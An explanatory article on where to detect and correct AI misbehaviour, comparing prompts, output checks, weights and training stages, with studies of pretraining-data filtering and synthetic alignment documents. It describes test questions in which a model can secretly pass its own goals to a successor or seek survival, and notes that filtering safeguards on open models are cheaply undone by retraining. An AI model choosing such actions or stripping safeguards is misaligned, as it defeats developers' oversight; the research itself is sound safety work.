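# Explanatory importance and intervention leverage: where to oversee an AI system

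## What shapes an AI model's behaviour, and the two questions to ask of each part

A large language model, the core of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. What it writes depends on many things that people could inspect or change. Pretraining data, the enormous body of text from which a model first learns, influences almost everything the model does later, but changing that data's influence requires training the model again. A prompt, the text that goes into the model with each request, takes seconds to rewrite, but the new wording works only while it is in the prompt and may change the behaviour only superficially. So the part of an AI system that best explains a behaviour is often a poor place to correct it, and sometimes a poor place to detect it.

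### One answer, followed backwards

Suppose a customer of an online pharmacy asks its chat assistant whether ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, a blood thinner. The assistant says the combination is fine, although it raises the risk of serious bleeding. This exchange involves the developer, the company that trained the model; the operator, the pharmacy that built a product on it; and the user, who typed the question. They have access to different parts of the system at different times.

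If the pharmacy has an output check, it is the last thing between the reply and the customer. The check is a separate program, often a second, smaller model, that reviews the finished text and can block or replace it. The developer or the operator, but not the user, can add or change a check at any time while the product is running. A check that recognised dangerous drug combinations would have stopped this reply, so the lack of one helps explain why the customer saw it. The earlier parts explain why the model wrote it.

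The prompt is one step back, and it contains more than the customer's question. The operator puts a system prompt before the question, a set of standing instructions that the customer usually never sees, such as to be friendly, keep replies short and mention products in stock. The instruction to keep replies short may have led the model to omit the warning. The pharmacy can rewrite its system prompt between customers, and the customer can rephrase the question. But the developer determined earlier, in training, how far the model follows such instructions. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, has them follow users and "developers" (its word for operators) except in specific categories that call for refusal or a safer reply. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a small set of hard rules that neither party can override and a larger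 set of defaults that they can. For example, a model should generally roast a user who asks for it, despite a default against abuse, but should refuse a request for help with a bomb.

The model's internal activity comes between the prompt and the reply. The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then reworks these lists one layer at a time, mixing in information from earlier tokens. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and runs again. The largest of the six open models in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), built at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 61 layers, and each token's list has 6,144 numbers as it passes from one layer to the next.

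That activity may contain a trace of the fact that warfarin and ibuprofen should not be taken together, even though the reply contradicts it. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies this kind of gap by comparing six open models before and after their later training. It reports that the later training changes how models read out what they represent internally. A probe, a small classifier that reads a property from internal activity, might detect the trace. Steering, which changes the activity while the model runs and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, might bring the fact into the reply. Both require access to the model's internals while it runs. The developer has that access, as does an operator running a freely downloadable model on its own machines, but someone typing into a chat window does not. The activity is also gone once the reply is finished, so steering must be repeated for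 every request.

The weights are the numbers that fix what each layer does to the lists passing through it. The K2 Team's largest model has about 379 billion of them and uses roughly 24 billion to process any one token. Unlike the activity, the weights stay the same from one customer to the next, so a fault in them can turn up in every product built on the model. Researchers try to find the layers, directions or units that carry a particular behaviour (localization) and to change the weights responsible (editing). The developer can do this at any point after training, and so can anyone who has downloaded an open model, though copies already on other people's machines stay as they were. Training set the weights and nobody wrote them by hand, so explaining them means looking at the training.

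The nearest stage of training is post-training. It starts with a base model, which continues text competently but, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), is generally not yet suited to specific practical applications. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main methods. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model further on chosen examples, and reinforcement learning rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. If rewards from people or automated graders favoured confident, soothing replies, that may explain much of the pharmacy's answer.

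Only the developer can change these examples and rewards, and doing so takes another round of training. This takes time, but it is a routine part of development. The K2 Team put its largest model through 13.3 days of post-training. It trained separate versions for five kinds of work, merged their weights in a few minutes, tested the result and then fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations aimed at the gaps the tests revealed. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers typically alternate between training and testing in this way until the model meets their specifications.

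Many developers now add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and post-training. The word has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between the two, typically on more specialised data, longer than fine-tuning and shorter than pretraining. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), 500 billion tokens of midtraining raised one model's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, from 60.7 to 64.5 after identical fine-tuning, but measurements on the base models did not reliably predict results after post-training. A developer who changes midtraining therefore has to run at least a short stretch of the later training to learn what the change did.

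In pretraining, at the far end, the model starts from nothing and learns to predict the next token of web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers. The K2 Team's largest model was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, compared with about 1.9 trillion in midtraining. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. If the text seldom mentioned the danger of the two drugs, or if many pages denied it, the pharmacy's wrong reply may originate here. Pretraining text can also shape behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on differing amounts of writing about AI and found that extra documents about well-behaved AI systems cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened such effects but did not remove them.

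Again, only the developer can make the change, and should make it before the run begins. Each stage starts from the weights the previous one produced, so new pretraining text means repeating everything after it. Pretraining also uses most of the computing power, so the K2 Team settled its main choices beforehand through small experiments. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the data, because developers rarely release it. *Olmo 3* (2025) is an exception, because its developers published both the training text and the larger pool from which they drew it, about 9 trillion tokens for pretraining alone.

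### Two questions, and two tasks of oversight

A component is anything along this path that someone could inspect or change. We can ask how well each component explains the behaviour, and how good a place it is to detect or correct that behaviour. A component has explanatory importance to the extent that the behaviour would have been different if the component had been different. It has intervention leverage to the extent that a feasible change to it brings improvement relative to the resources it takes, given the change's side effects and reliability.

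Explanations that point to different components can be compatible. Pretraining text affects the warfarin reply only through the weights, and the weights affect it only through internal activity. Someone who traces the reply to a gap in the text and someone who traces it to a few layers of the network may therefore both be right. But fixing the reply by changing the text would take very different resources from fixing it by changing those layers, and would have very different side effects.

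The question about leverage also has two parts, because oversight involves detecting a behaviour and correcting it, and the best place for one may be a bad place for the other. An output check is well placed to detect the warfarin reply, since every reply passes through it in plain words. But it corrects little, because it stops one message and leaves the model just as likely to write the next. Post-training is nearly the opposite. More examples of careful answers about medicines might fix the fault in every product that uses the model, but hardly anyone would have found the fault by reading the training examples. The K2 Team's fine-tuning of its largest model, for example, used 330 billion tokens.

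In the same project, long training on extended tasks made the team's smaller models prone to repetitive loops. The team collected the looping outputs, built pairs from them, each with a preferred and a rejected continuation, and added a brief final stage of training on those pairs. The explanation was therefore in one stage of training, the evidence was in the outputs, and the correction came in a new stage at the end. The team kept the long-task training that had caused the loops, presumably because the models' skill at such tasks depends on it.

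### Collingwood's car accident

Long before language models, the English philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood argued that people who can change different things will name different causes. His example in *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940) is a car that takes a bend, skids, hits the kerb and overturns. For the driver, the cause was cornering too fast, and the lesson is to drive more carefully. For the county surveyor, it was a fault in the surface or slope of the road, and the lesson is to build roads on which cars do not skid. For the car maker, it was a design defect, and the lesson is to lower the centre of gravity.

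They may all have the facts right. The speed, the road and the design all contributed, and each person picks out the condition he could have changed. Collingwood generalised this into the principle that, in the practical sense of the word "cause", the cause of a thing for a given person is whichever of its conditions that person can produce or prevent. He compared such a cause to a handle, and concluded that "for a mere spectator there are no causes".

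Another of his examples, which D'Oro discusses in *Why Collingwood Matters*, has a car stalling on a steep hill. A passer-by explains that the top of the hill is farther from the centre of the earth than the bottom, so climbing takes more power. This is true but doesn't help the driver. A mechanic opens the bonnet, holds up a loose lead and points out that the engine is running on three cylinders, which the driver can fix. But if the driver could flatten hills by stamping on them, Collingwood adds, the passer-by would have been right to call the hill the cause. What counts as the cause depends on what the person asking can do. A developer planning its next model can adjust the pretraining text, but the pharmacy can't.

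The example shows how an operator who blames the system prompt and a developer who blames the rewards can both be reasonable. But people can have reasons other than control for singling out a cause, as the philosopher of history William Dray argued in *Causal Laws and Causal Analysis* when he took up Collingwood's point. Two historians may argue over whether Hitler's invasion of Poland or Chamberlain's pledge to defend it caused the Second World War. They are disagreeing about who was to blame, since both acts were under human control. After an AI system fails, people can similarly mistake finding the company at fault for finding where to make the repair. Dray required a cause to be "important to the inquirer as well as important for the effect", which is close to the pair of questions above.

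Collingwood also gives no way of ranking the handles. A transport ministry that could slow drivers, resurface the road and regulate car design would want to know which of these prevents the most accidents for the money. Collingwood's principle doesn't help, because all three are causes for the ministry. Ross fills part of this gap in *Causal Control*, using examples from medicine. People call lack of vitamin C the cause of scurvy, but they don't call lack of sleep the cause of flu, even though it makes catching flu somewhat more likely. Ross argues that medicine selects the causes that give specific, probable and stable control over a disease. The wish for control is a human interest, but given that interest, it is a matter of fact which causes provide control. *Causal selection in context* (2025) notes that "objective" here means only that the answer does not depend on what anyone wants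 it to be.

Conditions that nobody can change pose a harder problem. On Collingwood's account they are not causes in the practical sense, and he accepted this. But Ross observes that doctors name gene variants as causes of disease even though they cannot alter them in their patients. Later philosophers tied causation less closely to what people can do. *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation* (Popa, 2016) compares Collingwood with James Woodward, who holds that one thing directly causes another if some possible intervention on the first would change the second while everything else stays fixed. The intervention may be purely hypothetical.

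Woodward's looser test suits explanatory importance, while intervention leverage needs something closer to Collingwood's handle. Collingwood might have accepted this division. In *On the So-Called Idea of Causation* (reprinted in the *International Journal of Epidemiology* in 2014), he advised replacing the word "cause" in its practical sense with talk of means and ends. A finished model's pretraining text easily passes Woodward's test, since different text would have produced a different model, but it is useless as a means of stopping the pharmacy's assistant from repeating its mistake this afternoon.

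## Measuring how much a part explains and how much can be gained by changing it

The claim that pretraining text explains the warfarin reply better than the system prompt does is quantitative, and so is the claim that the prompt is the better place to intervene. The same kind of experiment, changing one component and counting what happens, provides evidence about both.

### The share of a behaviour that disappears

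Take a behaviour that a developer can count, such as the number of test conversations out of 100 in which an assistant gives dangerous advice about medicines. The developer counts these failures in the system as it stands, replaces one component while leaving the rest alone, and counts again. The component's explanatory importance is the share of the behaviour that disappears:

*explanatory importance = (failures before − failures after) ÷ failures before*

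If a different system prompt reduces the number of failures from 40 to 30, the original prompt accounts for 25% of the failures. The figure is negative when a part was preventing failures. For example, if the operator deletes a line that refers such questions to a pharmacist and failures rise from 40 to 50, the line accounts for −25%.

How much a component explains depends on what replaces it. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* (Greenland, 2005) points out that the effect of smoking a pack a day is meaningless without a comparison. Smoking a pack a day can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking, and prevent it compared with smoking two packs. Similarly, when Tice and colleagues cut misalignment scores from 45% to 9% by adding documents about well-behaved AI, the original text accounted for 80% of the misalignment, but only compared with that enriched mix. Comparing a component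 with nothing at all can make the figure uninformative. For example, a model's weights would account for 100% of everything it does, because a model without weights writes no text.

Epidemiologists can never observe the same population both smoking and not smoking, so they must estimate one of the two outcomes. AI developers can often observe both, because they can copy a model and run the same 100 tests under two system prompts. Observing the effect of a change to the pretraining text, however, requires a second training run, and researchers who cannot afford one use estimates such as influence functions.

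### Why the share of variation is a different number

Researchers often report a similar-sounding measure, the share of variation that a factor explains. Suppose a developer runs one model under twenty system prompts, and the failures range from 5 to 60. The prompts explain all of the variation and the weights explain none, because every run used the same weights. If the developer had instead run twenty models under one prompt, the weights would have explained all of the variation. The shares differ even though the models and prompts could work the same way in both experiments.

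The geneticist Richard Lewontin made this criticism of his own field in 1974, in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (reprinted in 2006). If two men each lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volumes of mortar and brick would be absurd. Genes and environment also work together in this second way, so nobody can say how many inches of a person's height come from each. Geneticists had therefore turned to analysis of variance, which instead measures how much of the variation in height between people goes with differences in genes, a share called heritability, and how much goes with differences in environment.

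Lewontin objected that this analysis answers a different question. A low genetic share may mean that genes hardly affect the trait or that everyone in the population has the same ones, and the analysis cannot distinguish between the two. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a strain of fowl that develops yellow shanks when it eats yellow corn. A farmer who keeps several strains and feeds them all yellow corn sees the trait in only one strain and calls it genetic. Another farmer keeps only the susceptible strain, sees yellow shanks in the birds fed yellow corn but not in those fed white corn, and calls the trait environmental. The trait requires both the genes and the corn, and the farmers reach different conclusions because only the genes vary on the first farm and only the corn varies on the second.

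The analysis also doesn't predict what happens when someone removes a source of variation. If plant varieties differ most in height when it is hot, growing them all in the heat removes the variation in temperature but can increase the total variation in height. Similarly, an operator who moved all its models to one system prompt could increase the total variation in their behavior if the models differ widely under that prompt.

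Lewontin allowed that analysis of variance does describe how causes work in one case, when their effects add, so that a change of environment shifts every genotype by the same amount. He thought people usually assumed this without evidence. It would be a bold assumption about language models too, since an instruction would have to remove as many failures from a model that rarely follows instructions as from one that nearly always does. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complains that Lewontin's own examples blur the line between an effect and the measurable factor behind it, which makes it look easier than it is to get from observed differences to their causes. This criticism does not make variance shares a reliable guide to intervention.

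Lewontin noted that a trait can have a heritability of 1.0, the maximum, and still change completely after a simple change of environment, so it is dangerous in practice to read a high genetic share as a sign that nothing can be done. For example, according to *Challenges in Clinicogenetic Correlations*, people with phenylketonuria have mutations in both copies of the gene for an enzyme that converts phenylalanine, a component of food, into another substance. They develop severe intellectual disability on a normal diet, but stay healthy or have mild impairment if they start a fairly strict low-phenylalanine diet early. Doctors usually find the disorder by screening newborns and manage it through diet, according to *Incomplete Penetrance and Variable Expressivity*.

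Where everyone eats normally, differences in the gene explain nearly all the variation in who becomes ill. The counterfactual measure also captures the effect of the diet, because working genes would prevent the disability and the diet would largely prevent it too. Both score close to 100%, so the measure gives no reason to choose the diet over the gene. That choice depends on what doctors can change, how early, and at what price.

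### Interventions that nobody can carry out

One objection to keeping the two measures apart is that if explaining a behaviour means knowing what would change it, the best explanation ought to point to the best repair. James Woodward's account of explanation seems to invite this objection, since he argues in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (2000) that explanatory relationships are ones that people could in principle use for manipulation and control.

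But "in principle" is a very weak condition, since Woodward allows purely hypothetical interventions. The moon's gravity explains the tides, although nobody can move the moon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* adds that even in theory there may be no way to move the moon without otherwise affecting the tides, because any object massive enough to move it might disturb them directly. We can still use Newton's physics to work out how the tides would respond to a different pull from the moon, and that is enough for the explanation.

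Woodward also requires the imagined change to be surgical. In a drug trial, assigning patients to treatment should affect their recovery only through the drug. If patients recover because joining the treatment group made them hopeful, the trial has not shown that the drug works. The assignment also must not be correlated with other causes of recovery, as it would be if the healthier patients got the drug. A retraining experiment can go wrong in the same way. If filtering out harmful documents also shortens the training run by a fifth, a fall in failures may come from the filtering or from the shorter run.

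This hardly matters to the pharmacy's customers, since fewer dangerous replies are an improvement whichever part of the change produced them. A change used to measure explanatory importance must alter only the part being studied, even if nobody could make such a change in practice. Leverage requires a change that people can actually make, which may alter other parts too, provided that someone counts the side effects.

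People's intuitions about what caused an outcome don't reliably identify the best place to intervene. In *What Explains Causal Selection?*, Woodward reviews experiments on how people pick out "the" cause from several relevant factors. In one story, administrative staff are allowed to take pens from a secretary's desk, but faculty members are not. One of each takes a pen, and the secretary then can't write down an important message. Participants rate the faculty member as more of a cause, although both pens mattered equally. Woodward thinks such choices often carry useful information about where to intervene, but that people also choose badly by that standard. After an AI failure, an odd line in a system prompt is likely to attract attention in this way, even if ordinary training data contributed as much and neither was easier to fix.

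### What a change is worth

Intervention leverage puts the missing considerations into one ratio:

*intervention leverage = (expected improvement − side effects) ÷ cost*

Expected improvement takes reliability into account, so a change with an even chance of removing 30 failures or none has an expected improvement of 15. The measure also includes the computing power, staff time and delay that a change requires. Side effects must be measured in the same unit as the improvement, so someone has to decide, for example, how many needless refusals are as bad as one dangerous reply.

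An estimate of improvement has to be based on an action someone can take. Greenland criticises health researchers for estimating instead what would happen if a disease or a habit disappeared. His example is a heavy smoker who develops lung cancer at 51 and dies of it at 54. If he had never started smoking, he might have lived much longer, because his risk of heart disease would also have been lower. If a new chemotherapy had cured the cancer, a heart attack might have killed him soon afterwards. The benefit of preventing his lung cancer death is therefore undefined until we say how it would be prevented. Greenland adds that estimates based on removal are grossly overoptimistic, and can draw money away from rarer problems that have a good remedy and towards common ones that don't. A developer makes the same mistake by assuming that if the data account for most of a problem, fixing the data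 will remove most of it.

It is easy to leave side effects out of an evaluation when a method visibly works. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, altered the internal activity of four open models to push their text towards chosen topics. They measured how often the topic appeared and whether the text stayed grammatical, consistent and relevant to the prompt. Because they measured both, they found that the alterations often damaged the text and that asking for the topic in the prompt did better overall.

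Decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, has a related measure called the value of control. Shachter and Heckerman, in *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control*, define it as the most a decision maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control an uncertain quantity in the best possible way. The measure doesn't account for who could actually provide that control or what it would cost. Pretraining text may therefore have a very high value of control for a developer but low leverage, because changing it requires paying for a training run.

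The wizard must also act only on the chosen quantity. Shachter and Heckerman illustrate this with W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a man wishes for wealth and receives it through the death of his son. Their everyday example is a system upgrade that fixes old bugs and introduces new ones. Imperfect control can also be worth far less than perfect control, which is why *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* (Matheson and Matheson, 2005) rates interventions by their quality. For example, a filter that misses one in a hundred attempts to extract a password may be nearly worthless against an attacker who can try a thousand times.

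Controlling the wrong thing can make matters worse. *The Value of Information and Control*, a chapter section in a textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a person who can check for smoke before deciding whether to report a fire. The best strategy has an expected value of −22.6 points. If the person controls the smoke without knowing whether there is a fire, the value falls to −23.2, because the smoke no longer indicates whether there is a fire. If the person can see whether there is a fire and make smoke accordingly, the value rises to −2.0. Some components of an AI system are also useful mainly as signals. If an assistant's expressions of doubt help a pharmacist catch its errors, training it to sound confident removes that warning without correcting the errors.

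Leverage does not measure how much a change can achieve or whether it lasts. The ceiling is the most improvement that changing a component can deliver, whatever resources are used. Persistence is whether the improvement survives later training, new situations and attempts to undo it. A developer can measure persistence by repeating the tests after one of these challenges and calculating what share of the improvement remains. The result applies only to the challenge tested, since a correction may survive another round of training but fail in a long conversation. If either quantity were included in the leverage ratio, a change that needs very few resources could score well even if it achieves too little or does not last.

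### An invented example

This example uses made-up numbers to show how the measures can conflict. An assistant misbehaves in 40 of 100 tests. Retraining it on clean data would leave 5 failures and cost 1,000 units. Adding an instruction to the system prompt would leave 20 failures and cost 1 unit. Neither change has side effects.

| Change | Failures left | Explanatory importance | Cost | Failures removed per unit of cost |
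|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on clean data | 5 | 35 ÷ 40 = 87.5% | 1,000 | 0.035 |
| New instruction | 20 | 20 ÷ 40 = 50% | 1 | 20 |

The data explain more of the misbehaviour, but the instruction gives about 570 times as much improvement per unit of cost. Modest side effects would not reverse this advantage. If the instruction also caused needless refusals that together were as bad as four failures, its leverage would fall from 20 to 16.

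Now suppose that the operator can accept at most 10 failures, and that no wording of the instruction gets below 20. The instruction's ceiling is then 20 fewer failures, but the operator needs 30 fewer. Changing the instruction alone cannot meet the limit, even if the operator uses the remaining 999 units on it, because the same improvement cannot be made twice. Retraining meets the limit despite its poor ratio.

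The effects of the instruction and retraining could also differ in how well they last. Suppose the developer repeats the tests in long conversations, where the unchanged assistant still fails 40 times. The instructed assistant now fails 32 times, so the instruction prevents 8 failures instead of 20 and keeps 40% of its improvement. The retrained assistant fails 6 times, so retraining prevents 34 failures instead of 35 and keeps 97%. Retraining could also cost more if the developer had to pay for it again at every release.

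### Why the shares need not add up to 100%

In the example, the data account for 87.5% of the 40 failures and the missing instruction for 50%. These shares add up to 137.5% because at least 15 failures must count towards both, since either change alone would have prevented them.

Rothman and Greenland show the same thing with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. The yearly rate per 100,000 people is 1 among those who neither smoke nor drink, 3 among those who only drink, 4 among those who only smoke and 12 among those who do both. In the last group, giving up smoking would lower the rate from 12 to 3, so smoking accounts for 75% of their cases. Giving up alcohol would lower it to 4, so alcohol accounts for 67%. Some cases need both causes, so removing either one prevents them.

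The shares of cases attributed to different causes can add up to more than 100%, with no upper limit, because each case can have many causes. People who forget this can dismiss a real cause. In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that work exposures accounted for as much as 40% of cancer. Some critics objected that smoking, diet and alcohol already accounted for most cancers. Rothman and Greenland call that objection fallacious, whatever the true figure. Likewise, if training data contributes to 80% of a model's failures, changing the prompt might still fix more than 20% of them. When a failure depends on several causes, an engineer can prevent it by changing whichever is easiest to change.

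Backups produce the opposite result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of genes that produces a trait and a second group that takes over if the first stops working. Disabling either group alone changes nothing, so each has a measured share of zero, but disabling both removes the trait. Two sets of training documents could teach a model the same bad habit in this way. If removing either set alone leaves 38 of 40 failures and removing both leaves 2, each set scores 5% alone, but together they account for 95%. A developer who tested them one at a time might wrongly conclude that neither contributes much.

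Geneticists look for backups by holding one group of genes inactive while they vary another, and then doing the reverse. A developer can do the same with documents, prompts or parts of a network, but testing every combination of original and replaced components takes four runs for two components and 1,024 for ten. If some of those runs involve retraining the model, the developer has to decide beforehand which components are likely to substitute for one another and test those together.

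## Training data: what it explains and what changing it achieves

Few groups can afford to pretrain a model again just to find out what a body of text contributed to it. Tice and colleagues did this repeatedly with models of 6.9 billion weights. Each full run took about 20,000 hours of computing time on H100s, a common type of AI chip.

### Text about AI

Web text contains a lot of science fiction, journalism and safety research about AI systems that lie, seek power or resist being switched off. Tice and colleagues suspected that a model told to act as an AI assistant might behave like the AI systems described in its training data. They compared a model trained on ordinary text with models whose training text differed only in its content about AI.

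For one model, the team used a blocklist to remove documents that discussed AI or portrayed intelligent non-human characters, such as HAL 9000, in a bad light. This removed about 9% of the pretraining data, which they replaced by repeating other text. They trained two more models on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents written by other language models, which made up about 1% of the training tokens. These were mock research papers, news articles, textbook chapters and stories in which an AI faced a high-stakes choice and chose badly, for one model, or well, for the other.

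The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either pass on its developers' goals or secretly pass on its own. The misaligned action always brings something useful for many purposes, such as resources or survival. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks, and the team wrote no documents for them, so these held-out questions tested whether the effect carried over.

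The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. For the last column, every model first went through the same post-training.

| Text about AI | Main questions | Held-out questions | Main questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as it was | 45% | 40% | 35% |
| Filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% |
| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% |
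| Good examples added in midtraining only | 6% | 4% | 24% |
| Good examples added in a short final stage | 1% | 1% | 15% |

The text that the filter removed accounts for just under a third of the misaligned choices. Adding good examples prevented far more of them, even though all the original writing about AI stayed in the training data. A developer who traced the misaligned choices to that writing and deleted it would therefore have achieved less than half the improvement that came from adding examples.

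Removing a cause can do less than adding something that counteracts it, because the model still has to choose an action. A model that has read almost nothing about AIs in high-stakes situations has to rely on whatever else it knows. The added documents often describe an AI that considers the harmful action and decides against it, and Tice and colleagues think the filtered model never learned those considerations. Combining filtering with the added documents gave 4% before post-training but 16% afterwards, slightly worse than adding the documents alone.

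Adding good examples also had a more lasting effect than filtering. After post-training, filtering's advantage over the ordinary model fell from 14 percentage points to 4, while the advantage from adding good examples fell from 36 to 22. The model trained on bad examples did better than the ordinary one after post-training, at 27% against 35%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. But when they added the bad examples only in midtraining, the model was still worse than the ordinary one after post-training, at 45%.

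### How late the good examples can come

Changing only midtraining takes far less compute than starting again, and Tice and colleagues report that it captures most of the benefit. This is true of the base model, which did even better with the late documents than with the full run. After post-training, however, the late documents kept about half of the full run's advantage over the ordinary model, or about four fifths when the model was told in a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless.

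Adding synthetic documents even later worked better. The team trained the finished base model on another billion tokens, half from synthetic documents and half repeated from midtraining. After post-training, this model chose badly 15% of the time, close to the full run's 13%. It's not clear why a shorter, later stage should beat midtraining. The team trained each version only once because of the cost, so some of the differences may be luck.

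The side effects were modest. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points, though scores on some tests fell more. For example, the score of the model trained on good examples throughout fell from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning.

The questions are a bigger worry than the side effects. A model that guessed at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so 45% may reflect a weak preference, or a poor understanding of the question, more than a settled inclination to misbehave. The models also only had to pick a letter, not carry out a plan over many steps with real tools, which models this small can't do well. The held-out questions came from different books, but the same language model wrote both sets, and they covered similar risks.

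The effect appears to be narrow. Uplifting fiction about AI, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, worked much less well than documents about the kinds of situation tested. The additions also failed to prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave broadly. The post-training did not include reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, which large developers now routinely use.

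### Text that teaches a subject

Deleting training data has worked better for keeping knowledge out of a model than for changing its behavior. A model can't explain how to grow a virus if its training data never mentioned that virus, but it must still act in some way if all text about AI is removed.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models with 6.9 billion weights from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They built a list of technical terms from about 24,000 papers and kept every training document that contained fewer than two of them. This step cleared over 90% of documents with almost no computation. In one version of the pipeline, a small classifier then selected which of the remaining documents to drop. The stricter version dropped all of them. The filtered models did about as poorly on questions about the unwanted topics as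 models that the team had treated after training, and their general abilities did not suffer.

Dropping whole documents is imprecise, because a useful page may contain one dangerous paragraph and a harmless page may teach a model something in passing. GPT-2, an early language model trained on English pages, picked up some French from phrases quoted in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject.

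The researchers' classifier labels each token in context, since "virus" may be a medical term or a computer security term. They then tried two treatments for the tokens labeled medical. One kept the tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them. The other replaced them with a blank marker.

The replacement worked best. The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. This is a slowdown of about 7,000 times, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and their open-ended answers were often nonsense ("Bone cysts are a type of bacteria"). Their scores in other subjects stayed about the same, apart from a slight loss in biology. The slowdown also grew with the size of the model, which is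 encouraging for using the method on larger models.

A model doesn't need to know medicine to learn to refuse medical questions. After some training in refusal, models with blanked-out tokens refused medical questions about twice as often as an ordinary model, with no notable rise in refusals of other questions. Models with filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. Rathi and Radford think refusal is easy to learn with blanked-out tokens because the model only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That would also explain why they found the filtered models poor at telling one branch of medicine from another, so a developer couldn't easily teach them to refuse questions on one branch and answer questions on another.

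The method depends heavily on the accuracy of its classifier. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by discarding any text that seems even slightly suspicious, but this reduces the model's general ability somewhat. The classifier also detects medical knowledge, which is only a proxy for the text that makes a model better at medicine. Some text may build the skill without mentioning the subject.

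### How long the ignorance lasts

A person who downloads an open model can train it further on the missing material. Persistence can be measured by how much training this takes, and filtering is more persistent than unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model. Rathi and Radford compared their models with one treated by an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal handling of medical text. The unlearned model needed only a thirteenth as many tokens to return to normal as the model with blanked-out tokens, because unlearning had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

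O'Brien and colleagues further trained their filtered models on 300 million tokens of papers about dangerous biology, over 10,000 steps. The models got better at the subject but remained worse than the unfiltered model, whereas earlier safeguards added after training had usually failed within a few hundred steps. EleutherAI's blog post about the work, *Deep Ignorance*, calls this "resistance" rather than "robustness". The group did not expect filtering to withstand unlimited good data, but hoped it would be enough against people with little of it.

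Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) measure that resistance in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Their models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. This helps in designing medicines and might help in designing a dangerous virus. The team removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. Performance on viral proteins dropped, more so in the larger models, while performance on other proteins hardly changed. Most of the drop came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. For predicting the effects of mutations, this was the only family in which the team could be confident of any drop.

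Further training on the removed proteins restored the lost performance. The most expensive recovery, for the largest model, cost $47 to $79 in chip rental. Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that one of the training attacks in O'Brien and colleagues' study would cost about $50 for someone who already had a suitable dataset. Filtering can therefore be many times more durable than unlearning and still be cheap to undo. The main protection for a filtered open model is the difficulty of finding the data and knowing how to use it.

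Training against the removed text during pretraining may make filtering harder to undo. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them in one step after every 50 ordinary training steps to make the model worse at predicting the removed text. In a model of about a billion weights, an attacker needed 2.1 million tokens of medical papers to restore normal predictions of such papers, compared with 0.1 million after document filtering alone and 0.23 million after token filtering. Adding unlearning to document filtering raised the figure only to 0.15 million.

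Here again, adding a counterweight did more than removing data. But 2.1 million tokens is only about twenty novels' worth of text, and on medical questions the lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack.

Filtering has another weakness, which an attacker can exploit without training the model. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if a user or search tool put it in the prompt. Filtering therefore offers less protection in a model that can look things up. Methods that disrupt the model's processing of harmful material helped against dangerous information in the prompt, but none of the defences the team tried held up when an attacker also gave the model extra training.

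### What the change costs before training, and after

The filter in O'Brien and colleagues' study added less than 1% to the computation needed for training. The whole filtering run occupied 80 H100 chips for a day and a half, or nearly 3,000 chip-hours. A developer who thinks of the filter only after training also has to train a new model. At the 4 dollars per chip-hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume, the 20,000 chip-hours for a model of this size cost about 80,000 dollars. The largest models cost far more, and a company would also lose the months that retraining takes.

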